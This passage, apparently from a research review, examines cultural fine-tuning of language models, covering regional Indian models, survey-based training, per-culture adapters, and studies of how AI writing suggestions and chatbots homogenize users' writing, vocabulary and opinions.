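If a model never mentions the widow's waiting period, and choosing among its replies can't teach it to, a developer can supply the missing material by fine-tuning the model on advice, essays and survey answers from Jordan. This material won't contain her exact question, so the training helps her only if the model applies what it learned to a situation it hasn't seen. Studies of cultural fine-tuning usually report an improvement on some test. That improvement means more if the test differs from the training data and the model hasn't become worse for anyone else.

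### Six models built for India

Agarwal and colleagues compared six models built for Indian users (Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra) with six global ones, including GPT-4o and the base models of several of the Indian ones. They tested all twelve on values and everyday practices.

In the first test, each model answered the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map a hundred times. By default, the answers of all six Indian models were further from India's than those of the United States are, so an average American would be a better guide to Indian values than any of these models. Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20% closer to India but the Indian models only 6%. Asking in Hindi moved the Indian models 18% closer, mainly because it moved them towards the United States, which is nearer to India than they were.

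The second test used 94 questions from the Pew Research Center's international surveys on which Indians and Americans disagree. Agarwal and colleagues compared the spread of a model's answers with the spread in each country. Their similarity measure, Sim, is 1 when two spreads are identical and falls as they diverge (it is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance). The model's tilt is then:

tilt = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)

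normalized tilt = tilt / (1 − Sim(India, US))

The second formula divides by the gap between the two publics on that question, so questions with large and small disagreements are comparable. A model that answers exactly as Americans do scores −1, and one that answers exactly as Indians do scores +1.

One question asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country.

| Answer | Indians | Americans | Sarvam-M |
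|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 30% | 4% | under 1% |
| Somewhat good | 23% | 13% | under 1% |
| Somewhat bad | 11% | 19% | 1% |
| Very bad | 17% | 63% | 98% |
| Refused to answer | 19% | under 1% | under 1% |

These figures give a normalized tilt of about −0.7. Sarvam-M is on the American side of the question, but it is also far more uniform than the American public, over a third of whom gave some other answer. (Whether an Indian model ought to match Indian opinion on military rule is a separate matter.)

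Averaged over all the questions, Sarvam-M leaned 22% of the way towards the United States, further than Mistral 3.1, the global model it was built from. Nanda and Krutrim-2 also leaned towards the United States. The other three Indian models scored near zero, and none leaned reliably towards India. Two of those three, Airavata and Gajendra, did little better than guessing on a later test of etiquette, so their answers here may also have been close to random rather than balanced between the two cultures.

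### What the Indian models knew

The first test of practices used 46 questions about India from CulturalBench, such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. Every model did better on a similar set about the United States, but those questions may have been easier. Comparing each Indian model with its base model avoids that problem.

| Base model → Indian model | Correct on India | Correct on the US |
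|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Each question is worth about two percentage points, so Aryabhatta's gain and Sarvam-M's loss on India each come to roughly one question, and Gajendra's loss comes to five or six. The extra training did little to improve any of the four models' scores on India.

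The last test, NormAd, describes a social situation and asks whether someone behaved acceptably. In one example, Emily is at a friend's house in India and passes the salt with only her left hand. Mistral correctly judged this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M accepted it. When the question named India but didn't explain the norm, Sarvam-M got 35% of the Indian situations right, compared with 61% for Mistral and 33% for random guessing. There were only 29 such situations, but Sarvam-M still got seven or eight fewer right than Mistral.

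Even good scores on such tests would prove little. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticizes many cultural tests for relying on historical events, literary culture and outsiders' stereotypes. A model could pass them with guidebook knowledge and still be unable to help someone who is arguing with her in-laws.

The Indian models have between 7 and 24 billion parameters, and several build on global models from 2023 or early 2024. Agarwal and colleagues argue that small models are worth testing because they are prototypes for the much larger national models now being built, and tests can show early whether the training approach works. In the same study, Sarvam-M's writing suggestions also leaned towards Western examples.

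### Local language and local content

These results are stronger evidence against how developers built the models than against local data. The makers of Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra relied on translated English instructions and added only small amounts of native text, such as 6,000 Hindi articles from the how-to site WikiHow. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) cites research reporting a similar problem in Arabic models.

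Krutrim-2 is harder to explain, because an Indian company seems to have pretrained it from scratch. But a company in Bengaluru can pretrain on much the same web text as one in California. Krutrim-2 shows that local ownership isn't enough, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would learn from mostly Indian writing.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes an experiment by Jinnai that separated language from content in teaching models Japanese moral norms. A model trained on English text that reflected Japanese norms did better than one trained on Japanese text that reflected Western norms. A developer with a limited budget may therefore gain more from an English account of a Jordanian funeral than from an American grief guide in perfect Arabic.

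Czolgowski and Iyasele's own study, from September 2026, tests newer models: Bielik from Poland, Qwen3-4B from China and Gemma 3 from the United States. Each model answered one question from the World Values Survey, on how important God is in a person's life from 1 to 10. It did so as 63 types of person, defined by country, sex, age and education. The survey's latest wave didn't include Poland, so Slovakia took its place. The misfit between people and model is:

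distance = (1/9) × Σ |*F*people(*k*) − *F*model(*k*)|, summed over *k* = 1 to 9

Here *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at *k* or below. The distance is 0 when the two sets of answers match and 1 when all the answers in one set are at one end of the scale and all those in the other set are at the opposite end.

| Model | Chinese | Slovaks | Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik (Poland) | 0.173 | 0.249 | 0.288 |
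| Gemma 3 (US) | 0.199 | 0.306 | 0.293 |
| Qwen3-4B (China) | 0.436 | 0.286 | 0.348 |

Bielik matched the Slovaks better than the other two models did, but it also matched the Chinese and the Americans best, so its advantage may come from being better at playing a given person rather than from regional training. Qwen did worst on its own country. In the survey, 52% of Chinese respondents chose 1, the lowest possible answer, while Qwen mostly answered 7 or 8 when playing them.

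*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about origin, reporting that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries that built them. It also reports that changing the prompt's language generally makes no significant difference. That study scored reactions to debate statements on Hofstede's dimensions, whereas Czolgowski and Iyasele asked a single question about religion. The two results may be compatible, since a model could well reflect Chinese values on hierarchy but not on religion.

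### Filtering and labelling cultural data

A developer that can't commission new writing from Jordan might make better use of the cultural material it already has. Sahu and colleagues tried this in the second half of *The Culture Funnel*, with about 3.1 million training examples made by translating 50,000 English prompts into 66 languages. This data is hardly local, like most of the Indian models' data, so the experiment tests a way of handling general data.

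In their first method, Sahu and colleagues kept only the 15% of examples with a cultural label and used them to fine-tune Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model that had already finished its training. In the second, they kept every example and added markers for culture, subject, task, place and language to the end of the prompt and the start of the answer. They randomly left out many of these markers so that the model would also cope with prompts that had none. Because the example answers began with markers, the model could learn to identify the kind of request before answering it. They trained the base version of Tiny Aya this way and compared the result with the same training without markers.

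| Test | Change from training on the cultural subset | Change from adding markers to all data |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (etiquette) | +0.2 | +8.0 |
| BLEnD (everyday cultural knowledge) | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0 | +6.0 |
| Mathematics | −5.0 | 0 |
| General knowledge | −1.6 | +2.3 |

The columns aren't directly comparable, because the filtered training started with a better model (70.8 on NormAd, against 65.4) and had less room to improve. Still, the model with markers finished at 73.4, ahead of Tiny Aya Global, which was trained on a larger and more carefully chosen mix. The gain on BBQ is less impressive, because that test covers American social categories and the model with markers remained almost 20 points behind Tiny Aya Global.

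Scores on BLEnD fell slightly with both methods, so the markers evidently didn't add cultural facts. They did help the model judge behaviour, perhaps by prompting it to use facts it already had. This fits Daryani and colleagues' finding that models can describe many societies much better than they do by default. Markers might make a model more likely to bring up the widow's waiting period, but only if it has read about it.

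Sahu and colleagues suspect that material made for the purpose would work better than material filtered from a general collection. CultureBank, which Abdoli and colleagues cite, offers some support. Researchers built it from about 23,000 personal accounts posted on TikTok and Reddit, and fine-tuning on it improved models on cultural tasks for which they had received no examples. Because people wrote about their own experiences, these accounts are closer to local data than a translated prompt is.

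### Better scores from more uniform answers

Survey answers are the easiest local data to get, and many researchers train models on them directly. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) asked what else changes when a model's answers move closer to those in a survey. They fine-tuned six small models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Jordan, Nigeria, China and the United States. They then told each model the region, sex, age, class, education and marital status of 80 real respondents per country, and had it answer 31 questions in the role of each one.

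They calculated two scores, both from the same measure of similarity, *S*:

fit = average of *S*(model playing person *p*, person *p*)

diversity = average of 1 − *S*(model playing person *p*, model playing person *r*), with *p* and *r* from different countries

Two identical answers have a similarity of 1. On an ordered scale with *n* options, similarity falls by 1/(*n* − 1) for each step between the answers. If the options have no order, different answers have a similarity of 0. The published scores are the averages multiplied by 100.

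Fit improved in all six models, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but diversity fell from between 17.5 and 31.2 to below 11. Diversity among the real respondents was 37.9. A version of Gemma 2 scored lowest, at 0.5, meaning that it gave almost the same answers whoever it was playing. Diversity still collapsed when Americans and Australians were left out of the training data, so the cause wasn't Western answers outweighing the others.

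The scoring helps explain how this can happen. One question asked how much people trust those of another nationality. Of the respondents, 54% trusted them somewhat, 27% not very much and 15% not at all, which leaves about 4% for complete trust. After fine-tuning, nearly all the models answered "not very much" every time. That answer scores about 74 for fit on this question, because almost everyone is within one step of it. A model that gave all four answers in exactly the right proportions, but couldn't tell which person held which view, would score about 73, slightly lower than a model that erased the disagreement.

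A model could beat both by predicting individuals' views from their personal details, but Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research in which traits such as age, sex and education explained less than a tenth of the variation in most subjective judgments. Training therefore tends to reward a safe answer near the middle or the most popular one. The real respondents used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the fine-tuned models used between 1.1 and 1.7.

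The figure of 37.9 includes ordinary disagreement between individuals. Two Jordanians may differ as much as a Jordanian and a New Zealander do, so we can't tell from the drop in diversity how much of the loss was cultural. But a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer can't preserve differences between countries either. For one Nigerian persona, fit worsened in every model family, falling from 51.5 to 37.6 in one of the Qwen models.

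Zhang, Xu and Zhang suspect that fine-tuning squeezes many cultures into a small part of the network. In most of their comparisons, fewer than 10% of the neurons most active on these questions before training were still among the most active afterwards. They say this fits their explanation but don't claim to have proved it. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, so training on preferences or rewards might flatten cultural differences less.

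### How cultures interfere in one model

Training on many countries at once can cause flattening, but narrow training has its own risks. Czolgowski and Iyasele picked the five types of person that Bielik matched worst, all of them American, and the five that Qwen matched worst, all Chinese. They fine-tuned each model on about a thousand of those groups' most common answers to other survey questions, on topics such as politics, the economy and the family. They left out religion so that they could use the question about God to test whether the training carried over to a new topic. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes little compute because it freezes the original model and trains only a small add-on called an adapter. Bielik's training took under 14 minutes on a single chip.

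Bielik's distance from all five American groups shrank, by 16.8% on average, on a subject it hadn't been trained on. Advocates of local data hope for this kind of improvement, but the results for other groups suggest that Bielik may simply have started to rate God as more important for everybody. It moved closer to six of the twelve other American groups and further from the other six. Its distance from Slovaks, who are nearly as religious as Americans, shrank by about 10% on average, while its distance from Chinese people, who are much less religious, grew by 50%. The five groups it matched worst were all American before training and all Chinese people over 50 afterwards.

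After training on Chinese answers, Qwen became worse for four of its five Chinese groups, and 13.9% worse on average across all five. In the case the paper plots, its answers for older Chinese men moved further up the religious end of the scale. Both models therefore seem to have moved upwards, although one was trained on American answers and the other on Chinese ones, which is hard to describe as learning a culture. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen was too small, or that its earlier post-training made it hard to change, but they didn't test either explanation.

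A developer could easily have missed the damage. Neither model had become significantly worse on average across the groups outside the training data, because improvements in one country cancelled losses in another.

Interference of this kind is likely whenever one set of weights has to give different answers to nearly identical questions that differ only in the country named. In *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid it with CultureManager, a system that trains a separate adapter for each culture. When a text comes in, the model assigns it to a culture, a step called routing, and switches on that culture's adapter. If no culture fits, it uses no adapter.

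They tested Llama 3.1 8B on ten text-classification tasks, two for each of five cultures. The tasks included spotting hate speech in Arabic and stereotypes in Spanish. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which are high only when a model flags most of the posts it should and few others.

| Culture | No extra training | Survey answers, one culture | Survey answers, all five | CultureManager |
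|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31.0 | 43.0 | 37.6 | 57.2 |
| Bengali | 48.2 | 49.2 | 48.3 | 51.5 |
| Chinese | 30.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 49.6 |
| Spanish | 48.4 | 49.8 | 45.4 | 54.7 |
| Turkish | 44.1 | 52.6 | 44.5 | 61.7 |

Training on all five cultures' survey answers together did worse than training on a single culture's answers in four of the five cases, and it removed nearly all of the gain for Turkish. But when Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expanded the data with questions generated from the original survey, pooling the cultures improved results for Arabic, Bengali and Chinese and worsened them for Spanish and Turkish.

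### From surveys to other tasks

The table also shows that training on Chinese survey answers made the model worse at the Chinese tasks than it had been with no extra training. Knowing how important family is to people in China would not obviously help a model recognize spam or a sexist remark in Chinese.

CultureManager's training data resembles the task instead. GPT-4o receives a few unlabelled examples of the task and writes search queries about the culture. A search tool finds web pages, and GPT-4o turns their contents into about a thousand labelled examples per culture, in the same format as the task. For instance, a query about traditional values and gender in China led to a passage about rural parents who put their sons' schooling first. In four of the five cultures, the resulting model also beat one trained on a portion of the real task data, so the cultural material seems to have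 added something beyond practice with the format. Survey data still helped in a further test, where training on the survey first and then on task examples beat training on either alone in four of the five cultures.

The evidence has some weaknesses. No person checked the examples that GPT-4o wrote, and they come from web search results, so they aren't local data in the sense that Agarwal and colleagues want. Two of the ten tasks were spam detection, which has little to do with culture, and one of them accounts for about half of the large Chinese gain. Routing was over 95% accurate on most tasks, but the texts were in five different languages. Telling apart people who share a language, such as Jordanians and Egyptians, is much harder.

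Model size matters too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues repeated the Arabic and Bengali tests on Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times as large. In Arabic, it scored 65.1 with no extra training, 63.3 after training on survey answers, 67.6 with CultureManager and 67.2 with just a carefully written prompt. In Bengali, CultureManager raised its score from 33.0 to 50.7, while the prompt lowered it. Extra training helped more in Bengali, where the model started out weaker. These results cover only two languages, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, it would favour spending money on local data for the societies that models currently serve worst.

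Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, tried to make lessons from surveys carry over more widely by turning them into general rules. They gave a reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, 65 survey questions and the most common answers for each of 18 countries. The model summarized these as cultural norms, then used the norms to write reasoning that led to the right answers. The researchers trained the model on that reasoning, and its score on the remaining survey questions rose from 65.6 to 66.9. It also did best on CDEval, a separate test of six cultural dimensions, though by less than half a point over the best method that didn't use norms.

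So the training did carry over to a new test, but only slightly. Simply putting the norms in the same model's prompt raised its score by 2.7 points, twice the gain from training. The survey score also counts a country's most common answer as correct, so it rewards the uniformity that Zhang, Xu and Zhang warn about.

Better training methods may not close the gap completely, because people's survey answers are a poor guide to what they want in a particular situation. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in values questionnaires and also picked realistic situations that mattered in their culture, explained which values should come first in each, and described a suitable response. Their questionnaire answers only weakly predicted these priorities, which could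 even reverse between topics. For example, someone may put tradition first in a question about a wedding but independence first in a question about a job.

A model that reproduced the widow's questionnaire perfectly could therefore still misjudge what she wants from her brothers-in-law. More encouragingly, the same data showed that people's priorities were more alike from one situation to the next within one community and one topic. So accounts of how other Jordanian families handled a death should be more useful to a model advising her than a thousand Jordanian opinions about work and politics.

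### What the successes have in common

The methods that worked best gave the model some way to tell when to apply what it had been taught. Sahu and colleagues use markers to identify the kind of request, CultureManager uses a router to pick an adapter, and Wang, Zhu and Sang put the norms in the prompt with the question. Bielik's adapter had no such limit and changed the model's answers for everybody. The larger gains also came from training material that resembled the task or from rules available to the model as it answered.

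Hidden context again makes both conditions hard to meet for the widow. If she writes in English that she is struggling with a loss, a router can't tell which adapter applies and will leave them all off, so she gets the default. If she writes in Arabic, it will choose the single Arabic adapter, which has to serve everyone from Morocco to Iraq.

None of these experiments used the records of a real local service, such as a legal advice centre or a bereavement charity. Such records would be unusually good training material, because they contain people's questions in their own words and answers from someone who knows the place. They are also highly private, and a charity would need its clients' permission to share them. Agarwal and colleagues most favour pretraining a model on large amounts of text written by local people, which also hasn't been tested. The Indian results don't show whether it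 would work, because most of those models were trained on translations.

### An experiment in Jordan

A convincing experiment would train several copies of one capable model on equal amounts of different material. The first copy would get Jordanian survey answers, and the second would get English advice translated into Arabic. The third would get accounts and advice about marriage, money, work and raising children that Jordanians had written for the experiment. The fourth would get the same Jordanian writing with markers for place and topic. For comparison, the original model would get a page of Jordanian norms in its prompt, since that may be enough.

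None of the training material would mention death or mourning. The researchers would then test every version of the model on messages about bereavement, and on new messages about the topics in its training, to see how far the training carried over. They would also test other tasks, such as drafting a letter to a relative or deciding whether a joke is offensive. They would use messages written by Egyptians and Swedes to check whether the training had interfered with the model's answers to people from those countries, and a mathematics test to check for lost skills.

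Jordanians would have to judge the Jordanian results. Abdoli and colleagues had five leading models grade answers to questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic and compared their marks with those of native speakers. Four of the five models were too lenient, and all had the most trouble with criteria that depend on unstated cultural knowledge. The researchers work for Perle AI, which has its own network of human experts, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Native speakers can also disagree, and each answer in that study had only one human grader. The Jordanian test should therefore have several people grade each reply and should again report results by group, since a single average would reward a model that answered every Jordanian as if they were the same person.

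If the copy trained on Jordanian writing gave better advice about mourning than the copy trained on translations, the benefit of local data would have carried over to a new subject. If it improved only on marriage and money, developers could still use local data, but they would have to collect it topic by topic and would miss any topic they hadn't thought of, such as widowhood. If the page of norms worked just as well, developers would do better to pay Jordanians to write and update that page. If the advice improved for Jordanians but got worse for Egyptians, the developer would need separate adapters and a reliable way to choose between them. The researchers should repeat the experiment on a small model and a large one, because most of the disappointing results so far come from small models.

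## Whether the model changes its users first

The Jordanians who write the training material for such an experiment, and those who judge its results, may already use a chatbot every day. If it has changed how they write or which replies they like, the developer will train the next model partly on the last one's influence. A person may leave the model's words in an email or a post without changing her mind about anything. Or she may change her mind, in which case her later ratings will reflect the change too. The evidence for the first effect is much stronger.

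### Essays by Indians and Americans

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through the online platform Prolific. In English, everyone wrote short pieces about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, which they could accept with the tab key. The rest wrote without suggestions. GPT-4o had no instructions about culture. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

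Users' ability to reject suggestions, which some people cite in reply to worries about influence, did not keep GPT-4o's text out of these essays. The participants rejected 88% of suggestions, mostly by continuing to type, but 53% of the text in the average Indian essay still came from the model, compared with 42% for Americans.

The researchers converted each essay into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic was 0.48 when nobody had suggestions and 0.54 when everybody did. The effect size (Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation) was 0.44, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

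Similarity alone doesn't show which group moved towards the other, so the study also compared each group's aided essays with the other group's unaided ones. Suggestions made Indian essays more like unaided American ones (*d* = 0.22) and, to a lesser extent, American essays more like unaided Indian ones (*d* = 0.12). Both effects are small. They are also less certain than the study's statistical tests imply, because those tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent although only 118 people wrote them.

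The researchers then trained a simple program to tell Indian essays from American ones. It was right 90.6% of the time on essays written without suggestions and 83.5% on those written with them. On the emails alone, which didn't ask about any food or festival, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always answering "Indian" would have scored 55%. Better grammar doesn't explain the change, since suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

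Some of the lost differences were details of Indian life. One participant writing about Diwali without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. Another, who had suggestions, wrote about family gatherings, new clothes and gifts. The evidence that people changed their choices is weaker. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, and none without suggestions did. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 44% with suggestions and 54% without. Differences of this size often arise by chance in such small groups.

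### An Indian model in place of GPT-4o

Agarwal and colleagues' *Fluent but Foreign* used the same four tasks to test whether a regional model would preserve more of the Indian style. Of the 115 Indian participants, 24 wrote alone. The table shows how similar the other participants' essays were to the essays by those 24.

| Source of suggestions | Participants | Similarity to unaided Indian essays |
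|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 0.559 |
| Sarvam-M | 29 | 0.575 |
| Sarvam-M, told that the user is Indian | 26 | 0.578 |

Sarvam-M did slightly better than GPT-4o, but telling the model about the user made no reliable difference. The unaided and GPT-4o groups are the same sizes as the Indian groups in the first experiment and may be the same people, so this comparison may not independently confirm the earlier result.

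Sarvam-M, which also leaned towards the United States in survey tests, usually suggested Diwali rather than Christmas, but 92% of its first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, the model suggested a barbecue, which is how Americans celebrate theirs. Once told that the user was Indian, it always suggested something Indian first, but still described it in phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

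### Emails in Japanese and English

Both experiments had Indians write in English, so they can't separate the model's influence from the language's. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* by having 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write to a supervisor in their own languages. Each person wrote one email alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The researchers counted hedges, apologies and other signs of indirectness or politeness per 100 words.

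| | Change with direct draft | Change with indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese writers | −3.70 | 0.23 (size only) |
| American writers | 0.53 (size only) | +4.90 |

Drafts in the other culture's style had about ten to sixteen times the effect of drafts in the writer's own style. The influence worked in both directions, so a Japanese-style assistant would change American emails just as an American-style one changes Japanese emails.

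The result is partly due to how much of the text the AI wrote. On average, its draft supplied between 87% and 95% of the words in the finished emails, so their style could hardly have differed from the draft's. The researchers had also picked the drafts with the greatest contrast. And they analysed only people who had asked for both drafts, which left out 36% of the Americans and 3% of the Japanese. Some of the Americans who declined said they wanted to express themselves or didn't trust AI with delicate matters. The average effect on Americans would be smaller across the whole workforce.

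When people wrote without a draft, Japanese emails were still clearly more indirect than American ones, more than three years after ChatGPT's release. This is some evidence that AI has not yet erased the difference, although the study has no earlier emails for comparison.

These effects are partly mechanical, but that makes little difference for training data. If a model drafted nine-tenths of the condolence message that the widow in Amman posts, a developer that later collects it gets mostly the model's style under a Jordanian's name. A chatbot company can separate her words from the model's in its own logs, which record what the model generated, but that record is lost once she pastes the message somewhere else.

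### Whether opinions change too

A Hindu can leave Laxmi out of an essay about Diwali and still worship her, so to show that a model changes values, researchers have to ask people what they think after they finish writing. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,506 people after they wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to favour one side, and both their posts and their survey answers leaned that way.

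*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Science News warns that a biased model used by many people could sway a whole population's position on a policy.

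However, people don't always defer to AI. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 67% of the time.

All the writing tests took place in one sitting, so the changes might fade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether changes in moral judgment lasted two weeks. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then tried to make lenient people stricter and strict people more lenient. The lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. The strict ratings fell from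 7.5 to 7.0 and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings stayed about the same after conversations with a neutral chatbot.

Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so some of the shift this design measured might have happened without the chatbot. The neutral conversations are a poor check because they mixed high and low ratings, which could move in opposite directions and cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but the sample was small.

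A greater limitation for the question of culture is that the researchers told the chatbot to persuade and gave the writing assistants a side to argue. A model that suggests a grief counsellor to a Jordanian by default has no instruction to change their view of grief. The experiments show that people's views can change and stay changed for a fortnight, but not that ordinary use moves a society's values towards the model's.

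### How a loop could form

If using a model changes people and developers train later models on what those people write, each effect can strengthen the other. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a local custom is dying out. A later model learns this from her and people like her, and repeats it to her. She takes the reply as independent confirmation, though it is partly based on her own opinion.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turned this double counting into a mathematical model. There are *N* − 1 users who each make their own imperfect observations of some fact, and one AI that combines their beliefs and sends the result back. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of *λ*₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. What happens depends on:

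(*N* − 1) × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂

This is the factor by which borrowed confidence grows each time it passes from the users to the AI and back. At 1 or below, new observations eventually outweigh the borrowed confidence and everyone reaches the truth. Above 1, borrowed confidence grows faster than the evidence, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights of 0.1 reach the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. Qiu and colleagues point out that people give less weight to each member of a larger group, so even a billion users wouldn't necessarily exceed it. The proof also concerns questions with a true answer, and whether a widow should go back to work after a month isn't one. In matters of value, the danger is that disagreement disappears, whichever view remains.

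They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model playing people. Each copy had an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy, playing an expert, read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary, and the 100 copies updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the expert, and language models may defer more readily than people do. The simulation shows how lock-in could happen, but not how likely it is.

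Qiu and colleagues studied real use through WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Over the year, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also examined three dates on which the site switched to an updated version of a model, and on their main measure the trend in variety turned downwards after each switch. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant.

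An update can also change which tasks people bring to a model. The researchers call their evidence early-stage. Even if the loss is real, it shows only that users' messages became more alike, not that they became more American.

### Which side moved

A shrinking gap can mean that either side moved, and a small calculation shows how much an auditor could miss by measuring only the gap. Suppose that in each round of use and retraining, users move a fraction *a* of the way towards the model, and the model moves a fraction *b* of the way towards them. Each round leaves 1 − *a* − *b* of the gap. Adding up the users' steps over all rounds gives:

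users' total movement = *a* / (*a* + *b*) of the original gap

With *a* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.08, the users move a fifth of the way toward the model before the two meet. In Tao and colleagues' audit, GPT-4o was 4.10 map units from Jordan, so a fifth would be 0.82 units. If *a* and *b* are swapped, the gap closes at the same speed, but the users move four fifths of the way.

| Round | Gap left, both cases | Users' movement, *a* = 0.02, *b* = 0.08 | Users' movement, *a* = 0.08, *b* = 0.02 |
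|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| 10 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| 20 | 12% | 18% | 70% |
| End | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Small countries are at a disadvantage. The model influences each Jordanian user just as strongly however few other Jordanians use it, but Jordanians' influence on the model depends on their share of the training data. If that share reduced *b* to 0.001 while *a* stayed at 0.02, the users would move 95% of the way. In practice, people elsewhere would also pull the model in other directions, which could leave it even further from Jordanians' values.

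However, the calculation leaves out everything else that shapes a person's values, such as family, law and worship. Suppose that in each round these pull users back towards their starting point by 1% of the distance they have moved. With the first pair of numbers, users would get about 16% of the way to the model by round 26 and then slowly return. The model would follow them, and eventually both would reach the users' original position. Use would then correct the model, provided that the outside influences hold steady and don't come to depend on the model, as they may if parents and preachers use the same chatbot.

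### Traces in everyday language

The best evidence that models influence people outside the laboratory concerns vocabulary. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research on about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. That research compared the increase with an estimate of how common the words would have been without ChatGPT, and attributed the increase to the model. The review also traces the overuse to training on human feedback. If that is right, the preferences of a fairly small group of raters have already spread through a model into other people's speech.

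*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) is more cautious. The use of these words increased less in unscripted speech than in writing. Some of them may have been spreading anyway, in which case the models only sped up the change.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) identified the 20 content words that GPT-4.1 mini overused most in each language and counted them in news articles from before and after ChatGPT's release. These words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. On average, their frequency rose 15.1%, while the frequency of words that the model used about as often as people do fell 4.5%. Words for "emphasize" were among the overused ones in 24 languages, so one model's habits may be reaching languages as different as Hindi and Finnish. But journalists may have published AI-written sentences without changing how they write themselves,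 and more frequent use of words like "emphasize" is little evidence of a change in anyone's values.

Evidence on whether AI reduces the variety of people's ideas is mixed. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) cites a study in which people's work remained more alike after they lost access to AI. It also finds that more varied AI agents help preserve diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites a story-revision experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups that included people balanced diversity and creativity better. Another experiment it cites found preliminary signs that opinions became less polarized in groups of people and AI.

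Conversation may also widen a person's views. The widow might learn from a chatbot how other Jordanian families have handled a widow's return to work, which her in-laws never mentioned. If she changes her mind after hearing more, her new ratings may express her values better than her old ones did, and calling them contaminated would be condescending. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that in the cases where variety grew on WildChat, it may have grown because people learned to use the models for more things.

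*DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a way to distinguish learning from drift when people's opinions change. It describes a randomized experiment in which people discussed policy proposals with one of six models, while a control group chatted about travel. The researchers compared the changes in opinion with those in earlier deliberative polls, where people had discussed the same proposals with one another. For Jordan, the comparison would need to come from discussions among Jordanians, since Americans who deliberate together may well change their opinions in a different direction.

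### A baseline outside the loop

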